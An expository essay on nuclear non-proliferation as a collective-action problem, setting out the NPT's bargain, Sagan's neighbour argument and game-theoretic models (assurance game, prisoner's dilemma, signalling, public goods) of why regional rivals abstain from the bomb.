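# Nuclear restraint as a collective-action problem among regional rivals

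## The treaty and the argument about neighbours

Nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not already have them, has been slower than governments once expected. In 1957 American intelligence agencies named ten leading candidates for the bomb and thought that one of them, Sweden, would probably have its first weapon by about 1961. Sweden never built one, and Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, contrasts the estimate with the much smaller number of states that did. President Kennedy warned in the 1960s of 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In Diplomatic Courier's *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back?* (March 2024), Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who ran Jimmy Carter's non-proliferation policy, counted nine.

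Lack of means explains only part of the gap. Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons in a crash programme. Most of them chose not to. One explanation is that these states worried mainly about the neighbours they might one day have to fight, and that each could do without the bomb as long as those neighbours did without it too. On this view, a treaty backed by inspectors allowed each state to believe that the others were complying.

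### What the parties promise

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. Dombey points out in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that it has never been amended. The treaty divides its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Because this date is fixed, a country that tested later, as India did in 1974, can join only by promising to have no bomb. South Africa joined on these terms after building six weapons and destroying them in 1991.

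Five of the eleven articles in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), contain most of the bargain. The nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, Hood (2026) treats these two promises as central to the treaty.

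Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards apply to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, wherever these take place under its control. The nuclear-weapon states have no matching duty to open their own plants. Article IV preserves every party's right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to trade in the equipment and knowledge for it. But a country that learns to run reactors also comes closer to being able to build a bomb. Sagan counted 57 states that were operating or building power or research reactors in the mid-1990s, and observed that the treaty encouraged the trend.

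In Article VI, each party undertakes to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but the article sets no timetable. The two classes of state have quarrelled over this promise ever since.

A party may leave the treaty under Article X, which requires three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put the country's supreme interests in danger. The departing state decides whether such events have occurred. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. *Keeping the Non in the Non Nuclear Weapons States* (2018), a paper from the British-American security think tank BASIC, reports that India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and that only North Korea has abandoned the treaty. In 2024, Nye counted 189 parties, with North Korea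 still the only defector.

### Sagan's statement of the argument

Sagan's article compares three explanations of why states build nuclear weapons or refrain. One, which he calls the "security model", starts from neorealism, the theory that states live under no higher authority and must therefore look after their own safety. If a rival acquires nuclear weapons, a state has to balance against it. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, summarised this as "Proliferation begets proliferation." A strong state can balance by building its own bomb, while a weak one can rely on a nuclear ally for protection.

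Sagan writes that, on the security model, the NPT helps non-nuclear states overcome a collective-action problem. In a collective-action problem, every member of a group would be better off if all acted in a certain way, but each, deciding alone, has reason to do otherwise. If all the spectators at a football match sat, they would see as well as if they all stood, and they would be more comfortable. But each can get a better view by standing, and whoever is sitting behind then has to stand too.

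Each state would prefer to be the only nuclear power in its region. But it does not expect to remain the only one if it builds a weapon, so it is willing to abstain "if, and only if, its neighbors remain non-nuclear". The treaty makes it more confident that its neighbours will abstain too. At a minimum, it can count on enough warning of a breakout, a quick move, open or secret, from a permitted civil capability to a weapon.

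Sagan presents this as what the security model implies, without endorsing it, and then asks what is wrong with the model. His main complaint is that the evidence for it comes largely from coincidences in time between a threat and a decision, and from the statements of leaders, who have an interest in claiming that they acted for the nation's safety. Scholars too often observe that a state built a bomb, or gave one up, and then work backwards to the threat that "must" have appeared or faded. Sagan offers two other explanations, domestic politics (India is his leading case) and norms about what a modern state should own, and concludes that each of the three explanations fits some cases well and others badly.

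The clearest statement of the neighbour argument comes from a critic. Nye, who believed the argument, put it in similar terms from his experience of the job, so its source is no reason to suspect a caricature.

### Four premises

Sagan gives the argument in two sentences. Taken apart, it has four premises:

1. The preference premise: each state would rather be the only nuclear power in its region than live in a region where nobody has the bomb.
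2. The reaction premise: if a state built a bomb, its rivals would respond by building their own.
3. The joint-loss premise: a region where all the rivals are armed is worse for each of them than a region where none is.
4. The assurance premise: the treaty and its inspections make rivals confident enough of each other to hold back.

If A and B are unarmed rivals, A would most like to be armed alone (preference), but it could not stay alone for long, because B would follow (reaction). The lasting outcomes open to A are therefore that both have the bomb or that neither does, and A prefers the second (joint loss). So A abstains if B abstains. A also abstains only if B abstains, because the reaction premise applies to A too, and if B builds, A builds. The same reasoning holds for B.

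This still leaves two possible outcomes, both states abstaining or both building, and which one occurs depends on what each government believes about the other. A government that suspects a secret programme across the border has reason to start its own, even if the neighbour is innocent. The argument therefore relies on the assurance premise to reach the peaceful outcome. Confidence in the neighbour's restraint makes a government readier to abstain, and warning limits the damage if that confidence is misplaced. Article X provides some warning by requiring three months' notice of withdrawal, but a state that means to cheat will not give notice, so most of the warning has to come from inspectors.

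The premises are not equally secure, even on paper.

The preference premise is that every state wants nuclear weapons, but many may not. Potter reports political scientist Jacques Hymans's view that the NPT looks successful mainly because few leaders ever wanted such weapons. If Hymans is right, much of the restraint can be explained without reference to neighbours.

In Sagan's statement of the theory behind the reaction premise, states that face a nuclear adversary will eventually arm themselves unless they have a credible guarantee from a nuclear ally. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are the usual examples of this exception. All three live within reach of a nuclear-armed China and still abstain, so "if, and only if", taken literally, is false of them. American officials used the guarantee to discourage arming in the 1970s. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in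 the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987), Nye recalled that Washington had persuaded the South Koreans that they could not have both American protection and a bomb of their own. The argument is therefore most plausible for rivals with no nuclear patron, though Potter notes that several studies doubt how much such guarantees explain, even for Japan.

Sagan never states the joint-loss premise, but the argument fails without it. A government might know that its rival would follow and still prefer both having the bomb to neither having it. Support for the premise is easy to find at the global level. *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a chapter of the UN yearbook, records that in 1967, while the treaty was under negotiation, a panel of experts advising the Secretary-General concluded unanimously that more nuclear-armed states could not be the way to security. According to the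 lecture notes in NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), the treaty's negotiators were also concerned about accidental nuclear war and "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a smaller country's actions set the great powers fighting each other.

But each rival has to believe the premise, and a state that expects to lose a conventional war may disagree with a UN panel. It could be safer in a region where everyone has the bomb than in one where nobody does. Sagan suggests Israel, and possibly Pakistan, as the best examples of states that sought nuclear weapons in response to a conventional threat. Both are among the three states that never signed the treaty.

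The assurance premise fits poorly with the theory it is supposed to follow from. Potter distinguishes the treaty's role as a confidence-building measure from its roles as a legal barrier and a normative standard, and the neighbour argument relies almost entirely on confidence-building. Yet Sagan's security model also implies that confidence-building measures will probably fail in the long run, because states without a protector never stop suspecting each other. A consistent neorealist would expect the NPT to delay the spread of the bomb but not stop it, as Sagan himself says. The argument predicts lasting restraint only if inspections can reduce suspicion for decades, and neorealists are not normally that hopeful about institutions.

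### Does the disarmament promise matter?

Sagan infers that if non-nuclear states abstain because of their neighbours, it should hardly matter to them whether the five nuclear-weapon states keep their disarmament pledges under Article VI. On this logic the pledges are "merely sops to public opinion in non-nuclear countries", since keeping or breaking them would not alter those countries' security. It is easy to see how this follows from premises about regional rivals, because a cut in the American arsenal gives a government no information about a neighbour's reactor.

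Others read the treaty differently. The international lawyer Richard Falk calls the disarmament pledge the biggest inducement the non-nuclear states received. Potter describes a school of thought that sees joining as a trade, in which states gave up their right to the bomb in return for material benefits, eventual disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states, and the same abstention by everyone else. The neighbour argument includes only the last of these benefits.

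The negotiations are some evidence against the corollary. When the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967, disarmament appeared only as a declared intention in the preamble. Mexico wanted it moved into the operative text. Romania asked for a separate article committing the nuclear powers to specific measures, Brazil for a firm undertaking to halt the arms race, and India insisted that the treaty stop the existing powers from manufacturing more weapons. The final text included an article on disarmament, Article VI. A defender of the corollary can answer that governments often bargain hard for things that please the public at home. That answer is harder to apply to Romania's other request, for a pledge that the nuclear powers would never use or threaten to use their weapons against states that had renounced them. Romania, a non-nuclear state, evidently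 saw the great powers' arsenals as a danger to itself.

The corollary applies only to a state whose rivals are all non-nuclear. India's rival China is one of the five, and Chinese disarmament would change India's security. Russian disarmament would likewise change Ukraine's.

### The defence of an unequal treaty

The argument matters in practice because it offers an answer to an old complaint that the treaty allows five countries a weapon it denies to everyone else. Critics call this nuclear apartheid. De Gaulle's France was an early objector, even though it already had the bomb and would be one of the five. Its Washington embassy wrote that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the rest. New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots* describes how the "unfairness critique" later spread until most nuclear-armed states accepted it in public and American and British diplomats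 worked hard to show how much they wanted to be rid of their arsenals.

Nye replied in a 1985 essay, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality", that non-nuclear states serve their own security by accepting the unequal treaty. He later reprinted it in *Power in the global information age* (2004). In the 1987 interview, he was asked why anyone should renounce the bomb while the superpowers added to their own stocks. He answered that a number of states join because they want their neighbours kept non-nuclear and "inspectors there to see it". He said that worry about the superpowers' arsenals had a "symbolic" element, while worry about a neighbour's arsenal had a "practical" one. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some people wondered whether Ukraine should have kept the Soviet warheads on its soil. Nye (2022) still argued that, in the long term, all countries gain more from a strong non-proliferation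 regime than from arsenals of their own.

This is a claim about self-interest, and whether it also justifies exempting the five is a separate question. It is also more cautious than Sagan's corollary. Nye thought in 1987 that support for the treaty would be hard to sustain if the superpowers did nothing to rely less on nuclear weapons, and he had seen that resentment could have practical effects. Carter had offered to help India's civil nuclear programme if India opened all its facilities to inspection. By Nye's account, the Indians refused because they associated full inspection with the NPT, and the NPT with discrimination. He considered this an ideological reaction to a sensible offer. His account gives only the American side, and with a nuclear-armed China on its border, India may also have had security reasons to refuse. But if he read the refusal correctly, India denied inspectors access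 to its plants because it resented unequal treatment, and Pakistan lost whatever reassurance their reports might have given it.

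## Two rivals deciding whether to build: the assurance game and its alternatives

The preference, reaction and joint-loss premises each compare one outcome with another. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, offers a simple way to set out such comparisons. Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each choose either to build nuclear weapons or to show restraint, without seeing the other's choice. There are four outcomes: both show restraint, both build, only A builds, or only B builds. A two-by-two payoff table has a cell for each outcome, showing how much it is worth to each state.

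Rivals deciding whether to build can easily overlook one of the four possible outcomes. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money. The memorandum concluded in favour of building but never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis.

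The full table below gives illustrative payoffs for two nuclear rivals, A and B. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to restrain, A restrains too, because restraint yields 4 and building yields 3. If A expects B to build, A builds, because building yields 2 and restraint yields 0. B reasons in the same way. Joint restraint and joint building are therefore both stable, since neither state could gain by changing its choice alone, but both states prefer joint restraint.

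This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a story in Rousseau. Hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing. Every hunter most wants everybody to stay, but he will chase a rabbit himself if he thinks someone else is about to. He might think so, Jervis writes, because another hunter may not understand the situation, may lose his self-control when a rabbit runs past, or may distrust a third. Saying any of this aloud makes things worse, because the others will then expect the speaker to leave.

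The word "assurance" comes from economics. *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen 1967), an article on how much a society should save, distinguishes an "assurance problem" from an "isolation paradox". In the isolation paradox, each person does better by not contributing, whatever the rest do, so a promise to contribute has to be enforceable. In the assurance problem, each person will contribute without being forced, once confident that the others will too. The NPT has inspectors but no police force, so it can do far more for rivals with an assurance problem than for rivals in an isolation paradox.

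### The game in Sagan's wording

In the table above, each state's best outcome is shared restraint, whereas in Sagan's version of the neighbour argument, each state would most like to be the only nuclear power in its region.

Under the preference premise, a state prefers building alone to joint restraint. Under the joint-loss premise, it prefers joint restraint to joint building. The reaction premise implies that it would rather match a rival's bomb than go without, so it prefers joint building to restraining alone. This is the ranking in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by building whether or not the other does. A and B therefore both build, though both would prefer joint restraint to that outcome.

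Reversing one premise at a time gives the other games.

| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Premise reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | build alone | both restrain | both build | restrain alone | none |
| Assurance game | both restrain | build alone | both build | restrain alone | preference |
| Chicken | build alone | both restrain | restrain alone | both build | reaction |
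| Deadlock | build alone | both build | both restrain | restrain alone | joint loss |

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. In the nuclear version, each state would rather live unarmed beside a nuclear rival than have both sides armed. A can then win by starting first and convincing B that it will not stop. The tactics Jervis mentions for this include commitment, feigned irrationality and pretending not to understand the situation. In an assurance game, the same tactics would frighten B into building. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found a similar division in a bargaining model. One side's toughness provokes the other's when conflict would do little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, and otherwise discourages it.

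In deadlock both states build, and neither would have wanted an agreement to stop. There is no collective-action problem for a treaty to solve.

Governments can see what their rivals do but must guess how they rank the outcomes. A state with a secret weapons programme could be in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in an assurance game in which it has come to fear its neighbour. The right response differs in each case, since reassurance might end the frightened state's programme but would be wasted on a state in deadlock.

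The prisoner's dilemma poses a problem for Sagan's wording. Jervis notes that if the game is played only once, the only rational choice is to defect, which here means to build. A state with the preferences Sagan describes would therefore build even if it were certain its neighbours would abstain. To preserve the claim that it would abstain if they did, one can either drop the premise about preferences and treat the situation as an assurance game, or keep the premise and assume the game continues over time, so that a state that builds faces its rival's response.

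### How much trust an assurance game requires

Take the first table again, and let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will restrain. If A restrains, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 4p. If A builds, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when

4p ≥ 2 + p, so p ≥ 2/3.

This figure is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is a state's better choice. A government that thinks its rival as likely to build as not will build, even though the outcome it wants most is a region without the bomb. For any payoffs in an assurance game, the threshold is

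(both build − restrain alone) ÷ [(both build − restrain alone) + (both restrain − build alone)].

The numerator is how much better off a state is with a bomb than without one if its rival has one too. The last bracket is how much worse off the state is if it builds when its rival would have held back.

If building alone is worth 3.5 instead of 3, each state still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but the threshold rises to 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8. A government that is 75 per cent sure its rival will show restraint would have held back before, but now builds. As the value of building alone approaches 4, the threshold approaches 1, or certainty. Above 4 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and if the states choose only once, each does better by building, however much it trusts the other.

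Jervis thought that the fear of restraining alone was the strongest motive for arming. If restraining alone is worth 1 instead of 0 in the original table, the threshold for restraint drops from 2/3 to 1/2. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may go after the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, while a well-fed one can survive being wrong about them. A state that can survive a period of inferiority can also wait to see what its rival does before choosing. American officials disagreed about whether the United States was in that position when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviets got there first.

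Making joint building worse also lowers the threshold. If its value falls from 2 to 1, the threshold again drops to 1/2. If its value fell below 0, joint building would be worse than restraining alone, so each state would restrain whatever its rival did. But if each state most wanted a monopoly, the same fall below 0 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken, in which a reckless government can exploit a cautious one. Jervis's ideal is a state that would suffer little if its rival cheated but a great deal, over the long run, if cooperation collapsed.

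### How the rival's reaction can restrain a state that wants a monopoly

Sagan argues that states show restraint because they do not expect to remain the only nuclear power for long. A payoff table for a single choice leaves this out, because the game ends before the other state can respond.

Suppose instead that the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma every year. Building alone is worth 5 a year, joint restraint 3, joint building 1, and restraining alone 0. Governments value later payoffs less than present ones, so we multiply a payoff by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, for each year of delay. If d is 0.9, a payoff next year is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff now. A government that expects to fall from power soon, or to be at war, will have a low d.

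B restrains until A has built a bomb, and then takes k years to match it. After that both have nuclear weapons permanently. If A restrains, it gets 3 a year for ever, which adds up to 3 ÷ (1 − d) once discounted. If A builds, it gets 5 for k years and 1 from then on, which adds up to (5 − 4d^k) ÷ (1 − d). Restraint is therefore at least as good when

3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, so d^k ≥ 1/2.

By building, A gains 2 a year during its head start and loses 2 a year afterwards. The condition is met when the years after B catches up matter to A at least as much as the years before. If B catches up after one year, d has to be at least 0.5, so even a rather short-sighted government would hold back. If B takes three years, d has to be at least about 0.79, and if it takes ten, about 0.93.

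B's threat to respond is believable because, once A has the bomb, B gets 1 by matching it and 0 by going without. In a game of chicken, B would do better to go without, so A could build without fearing a response.

Late detection undermines restraint because it lengthens the head start. If B learns of A's programme on the day it begins, and can build as fast as A can, A has no head start, so k is zero, d^k is 1, and building brings A no advantage however impatient it is. If B learns of the programme only from A's first nuclear test, A will be the sole nuclear power for as long as B needs to build a weapon from scratch, and each year of earlier warning would shorten that period by a year.

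A long head start also increases the danger to a state that trusted its rival. Suppose that each government chooses between building at once and restraining until it finds the other building, and that the discount factor d is 0.8. With a head start of one year, the discounted average yearly payoffs are 3 if both restrain, 1.8 for a state that builds against a restrained rival, 1 if both build, and 0.8 for the rival it surprised. These payoffs are ranked as in an assurance game. Jervis makes the general point that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely can be analysed in much the same way as a stag hunt. Fear of the rival's reaction makes joint restraint the best outcome even for a state that would welcome a monopoly. The trust threshold can be calculated as before.

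| Head start in years (k) | Lowest d at which restraint can pay | Trust threshold when d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.84 | none is high enough |

The payoffs are invented, so the exact figures mean little, but the threshold rises very steeply. With payoffs and patience unchanged, adding two years to the head start raises the trust a state needs from hardly any to near-certainty. Sagan's wording and the assurance game therefore describe the same situation if rivals can detect and match a bomb quickly, but quite different situations if they cannot.

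Another way to keep the stakes of each move low, Jervis suggests, is to break one large exchange into a series of small ones. Each side can then check what the other has done before taking the next step, and loses little if the other cheats.

### Rivals that do not fit the premises

The neighbour argument still holds for a state that does not want a nuclear monopoly. Jervis gives two good reasons not to want one: military superiority may not translate into territory or influence, and a state that exploits others makes them quicker to arm against it later. Such a state ranks joint restraint first, so it needs only assurance that its rivals will also hold back, and its restraint no longer rests on the threat of a matching bomb. The argument is stronger without the premise that states prefer a monopoly. It cannot account for a state that would refuse the bomb even if its rivals had it, because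 that state's restraint does not depend on its neighbours.

The joint-loss premise is harder to defend. A state that expects to lose a conventional war, and therefore prefers both sides armed to neither, has deadlock preferences. Joint restraint then fails even if the stronger rival sincerely prefers it, because the weaker state will build anyway and the stronger one will want to match it.

South Africa shows that a conventional threat can lead a government to build nuclear weapons even when none of its neighbours has them. In a 1993 speech to parliament, which Sagan cites, President F. W. de Klerk said the country had wanted a deterrent because of Soviet expansion in southern Africa, the build-up of Cuban forces in Angola, and its own isolation. If Soviet-backed forces attacked, the government reportedly planned to reveal its small arsenal and, if necessary, drop a bomb over the ocean, hoping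 to frighten the United States into intervening. De Klerk had an interest in presenting the programme this way, but on his account, South Africa had no reason to forgo nuclear weapons just because its neighbours had done so.

Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, disputed the joint-loss premise more generally. From 1981 he argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more peaceful. Conventional wars often begin because a government thinks it can win with tolerable losses. Against a nuclear-armed opponent, even a small chance of retaliation makes the possible losses enormous, which is hard for any government to overlook. A few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack, so poor states can deter rich ones. If Waltz is right, two hostile neighbours may both be safer with the bomb than without it.

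Waltz's argument is weakest in its assumption of "surviving" forces. A new nuclear power may have only a handful of weapons at sites its enemy knows, which gives the enemy a reason to strike early. His argument also concerns deliberate war, whereas the NPT's drafters worried about accidents as well. If joint building is as frightening as he says, it may lead to a game of chicken, with each government tempted to push a crisis further in the belief that the other will back down. Jervis thought that mutual deterrence could make cooperation easier, since neither side would lose much if the other cheated on an agreement. That supports Waltz's description of rivals whose forces are already secure, but a state deciding whether to start a programme would first have to live through the years when its own were vulnerable.

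An ally's guarantee can also change a weaker state's ranking, and so can a stronger rival that makes itself less threatening. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American analysts thought both superpowers would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable Soviet Union would be easier to cooperate with. But it would also be harder to coerce. A government that enjoys being stronger than its neighbour may not want to give up some of its ability to coerce, even to prevent a nuclear programme.

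The reaction premise fails when the rival cannot catch up. In the repeated game, this means that k has no limit, d^k falls towards zero, and a state that wants a monopoly can have one. One country's technical backwardness therefore gives its neighbour a reason to build. Still, a rival without a nuclear industry can respond in other ways. It can look for a nuclear ally, which would bring a nuclear deterrent into the region anyway. It can also ask for help or use force before the weapon is ready. Israel used force in this way when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen 2012) models a powerful state that fears another's programme and can attack it or pay to end it. In that model, inspections usually make a peaceful result more likely.

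Real governments also have more than two options. After its 1974 test, India accumulated the material and components for a moderate-sized arsenal but held off testing again or deploying weapons. Sagan describes a realist interpretation in which this policy was meant to deter China without prompting other neighbours to start programmes. A government that stops halfway may hope that one rival will see it as a builder and another as an abstainer.

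### How a small doubt can spread

So far, A has known how B ranks the outcomes and has been unsure only about what B will do. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied the case where neither rival knows how much the other wants weapons.

In the model, both states get 0 if neither arms. A state that arms incurs a cost c, which only its own government knows, and gains an advantage g if it arms alone. A state that restrains while its rival arms suffers a loss L, which is larger than any possible cost of arming. A state whose cost is above g is in an assurance game, while one whose cost is below g will arm whatever its rival does. The cost need not be financial. It may be low because a leader enjoys the prestige of the bomb, an important group at home wants it, or the country has found a supply of fissile material.

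If p is again the probability that the rival restrains, a state does better by arming when

c ≤ p × g + (1 − p) × L.

Suppose g is 0.4, L is 10, and every cost between 0 and 8 is equally likely. Only 5 per cent of possible governments have a cost below 0.4 and are determined to arm, but A has to allow for the chance that B is one of them. At p = 0.95 the right-hand side is 0.88, so any government with a cost up to 0.88 is better off arming, which is 11 per cent of them. B can work this out and has to allow for an 11 per cent chance that A will arm. At that level of risk, 18 per cent of governments would arm. Repeating the reasoning raises the share to 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, and then to all of them. Both states arm, though probably neither was determined to, and both would have been better off if neither had armed.

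Baliga and Sjöström prove that this can happen however rare determined builders are, as long as there is some chance of meeting one. The condition is that, for every cost c, the share of governments with costs no higher than c, multiplied by L, is at least c. In other words, there must be enough governments at each level of reluctance to alarm those at the next. If nearly all governments other than the determined 5 per cent had costs between 6 and 8, the spiral would stop at the first step, because a government with a cost of 6 arms only if it thinks there is at least a 58 per cent chance that its rival will. The spiral also stops if one side's cost is public knowledge, so it requires each side to be unsure of the other's cost.

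Few cabinets reason through eight rounds of what the other side thinks they think. But even two rounds raise the share that would arm from 5 to 18 per cent, so the mechanism weakens restraint somewhat even when governments are not perfectly logical.

The model also allows only one decision, so nobody in it worries about provoking a response. Balsgaard's *Arms Races and War* (2016) adds this worry by repeating a version of the game, with nuclear weapons as the arms. If d is above 1/2, the repeated game has an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing) in which only the most determined governments build at the start, and even some that would like a monopoly hold back. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, g at 0.2, L at 0.8 and d at 0.9, his formulas imply that half of all governments arm in the one-shot game and about 6 per cent arm in the first period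 of the repeated game.

Balsgaard's more surprising result is that a larger share of pacifist states can lead more states to start building in the repeated game. Pacifist states are those whose cost of building exceeds L, the loss from going without, so they would never respond to a rival's bomb by building their own. If L falls to 0.6, their share doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. In the one-shot game, the share of states that arms then falls from a half to a third. In the repeated game, the share that starts building rises from about 6 to 11 per cent, because a state seeking a nuclear monopoly is less likely to face retaliation. Balsgaard offers his model as an explanation for the small number of nuclear powers. It shows that conditional restraint can be an equilibrium despite some uncertainty about motives, but this doesn't prove that governments reached it.

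### What talk can repair

Talking may not relieve mutual fear, because every state wants its rival to disarm, whatever it plans to do itself, and so has reason to claim that it is peaceful. If they all make the same claim, nobody learns anything from it.

Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this. In their model, each state can send a nonbinding message, either conciliatory ("dove") or aggressive ("hawk"), before choosing whether to build. Governments with high costs, which are reluctant to arm, say dove. So do those with the lowest costs, which mean to arm and want to catch a trusting rival off guard. Governments with costs in between are fairly inclined to arm but mainly want to do whatever their rival does, and they say hawk. If both sides say hawk, each learns that the other is not a determined builder, and neither builds. If one says hawk and the other dove, both build. If both say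 dove, the reluctant governments refrain and the determined ones arm.

The fairly tough governments accept a greater risk of an arms race in return for knowing what their rival will do. Because they do not send the "dove" message, fear no longer spreads from the determined governments to the reluctant ones. If determined builders are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

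In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, talk would achieve none of this, since each side would build regardless of what the other said. Talk also does not protect a reluctant government that meets a determined one. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. British ministers knew they could not judge Germany's real strength and decided that trusting Hitler was worth the risk, but he had no intention of keeping the agreement. In the model, an arms control treaty that no authority can enforce is only another message, and the governments with the worst intentions are as ready to sign it as the most peaceful ones.

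## Restraint among many states as a public good

If one of two rivals builds a nuclear bomb, the other can respond by building its own. But the NPT has about 190 parties, and most of them will never fight each other. Peru is a little safer because Egypt has no nuclear weapons, but Peru can neither reward Egypt for its restraint nor threaten to retaliate if Egypt builds them.

When many people share a benefit in this way, economists expect too few of them to help pay for it. A public good is a benefit that is non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying it, whether or not they helped to pay, and non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. The light from a lighthouse is the textbook example. Every shipowner can steer by it without paying, so each is tempted to free-ride and leave the cost to the rest, and the lighthouse may never be built.

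It helps to consider the parts of non-proliferation separately, because a neighbour's abstention, a worldwide norm and the work of inspecting and punishing give very different results on the two tests for a public good. Writers on the treaty often call non-proliferation a single public good, but the essays in *State Behavior and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Fields 2014) deal with what the publisher's summary calls a "constellation of agreements, initiatives, and norms".

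Suppose A, B and C are rivals in one region. If B abstains from building nuclear weapons, A and C are both safer, and the benefit is non-rival because A's safety does not reduce C's. But B will build weapons if A does, so A keeps the benefit only while it also abstains. This makes B's restraint excludable, like a club good. A state that armed while its rivals abstained would be free riding, but only until they caught up. The prospect of reciprocal arming is therefore the main deterrent to free riding, but it does not affect only the free rider, because the weapons B builds in response to A also threaten C, which has not armed.

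The worldwide expectation that respectable states do without nuclear weapons meets both tests of a public good. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet they cannot be excluded from the benefit of living in a world with fewer nuclear powers because others did. Most countries give up very little by respecting the norm, since they have no enemy that would justify building a bomb. Only the few that have such an enemy are tempted to free-ride. The norm is more likely to suffer if violations have no consequences, which somebody has to impose.

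Free-riding mainly threatens the third kind of work, inspection and enforcement, which also meets both tests for a public good and is expensive. Every country in the region can use the same inspector's report on a reactor. Sanctions that stop a weapons programme protect the states that kept trading with the violator as well as those that gave up the trade. Suppose that imposing effective sanctions would cost a state 6, and that success would be worth 2 to each of ten states. The group would gain because the benefits total 20, but no state will spend 6 to get 2. Reciprocity does not help much, because few governments will start a second dispute to punish a state for staying out of the first.

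### The lowest stretch of the wall

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that the temptation to free-ride depends on how individual contributions combine. He imagined a low-lying, circular island on which each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its edge. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the smallest contribution determines everyone's protection, which makes the wall a weakest-link good. A citizen who skimps floods his own land along with everyone else's, so he has little reason to free-ride. He also has no reason to build higher than his least careful neighbour does.

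A best-shot good is at the other extreme, since only the largest contribution counts. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit saves the city, so everyone is happy to leave the expense to whoever has the best battery.

A region without nuclear weapons is a weakest-link good, because one state that builds them is enough to end it. Doubt about whether rivals will hold back threatens it more than free-riding does, and that doubt grows with the number of rivals. In the first two-state example, a government needed to think its rival at least two-thirds likely to show restraint. Suppose it now has nine rivals and a bomb in any of their hands would be as bad for it as before. If it considers each rival 95 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all nine will is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so the government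 builds despite its high trust in each rival. With seven rivals, the chance would be 70 per cent and it would show restraint.

On the neighbour argument, a state that abandons nuclear restraint endangers only the members of its own rivalry, unless one of them also belongs to another. These groups are usually small, since few states have as many as nine serious rivals. Pakistan's bomb, for example, did not endanger Argentina.

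Inspection and enforcement combine contributions in other ways. Coercion is close to a best-shot good, since pressure from one very powerful state may be enough. Export control is a weakest-link good, because a government looking for a plant to make weapons material needs only one willing seller. That seller keeps all the profit but shares the danger with everyone else, a problem that Hirshleifer's island does not have. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that without a cartel to regulate transfers, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder. In her account, the United States and the Soviet Union blocked this route to the bomb, but the conditions that let them do so may be eroding.

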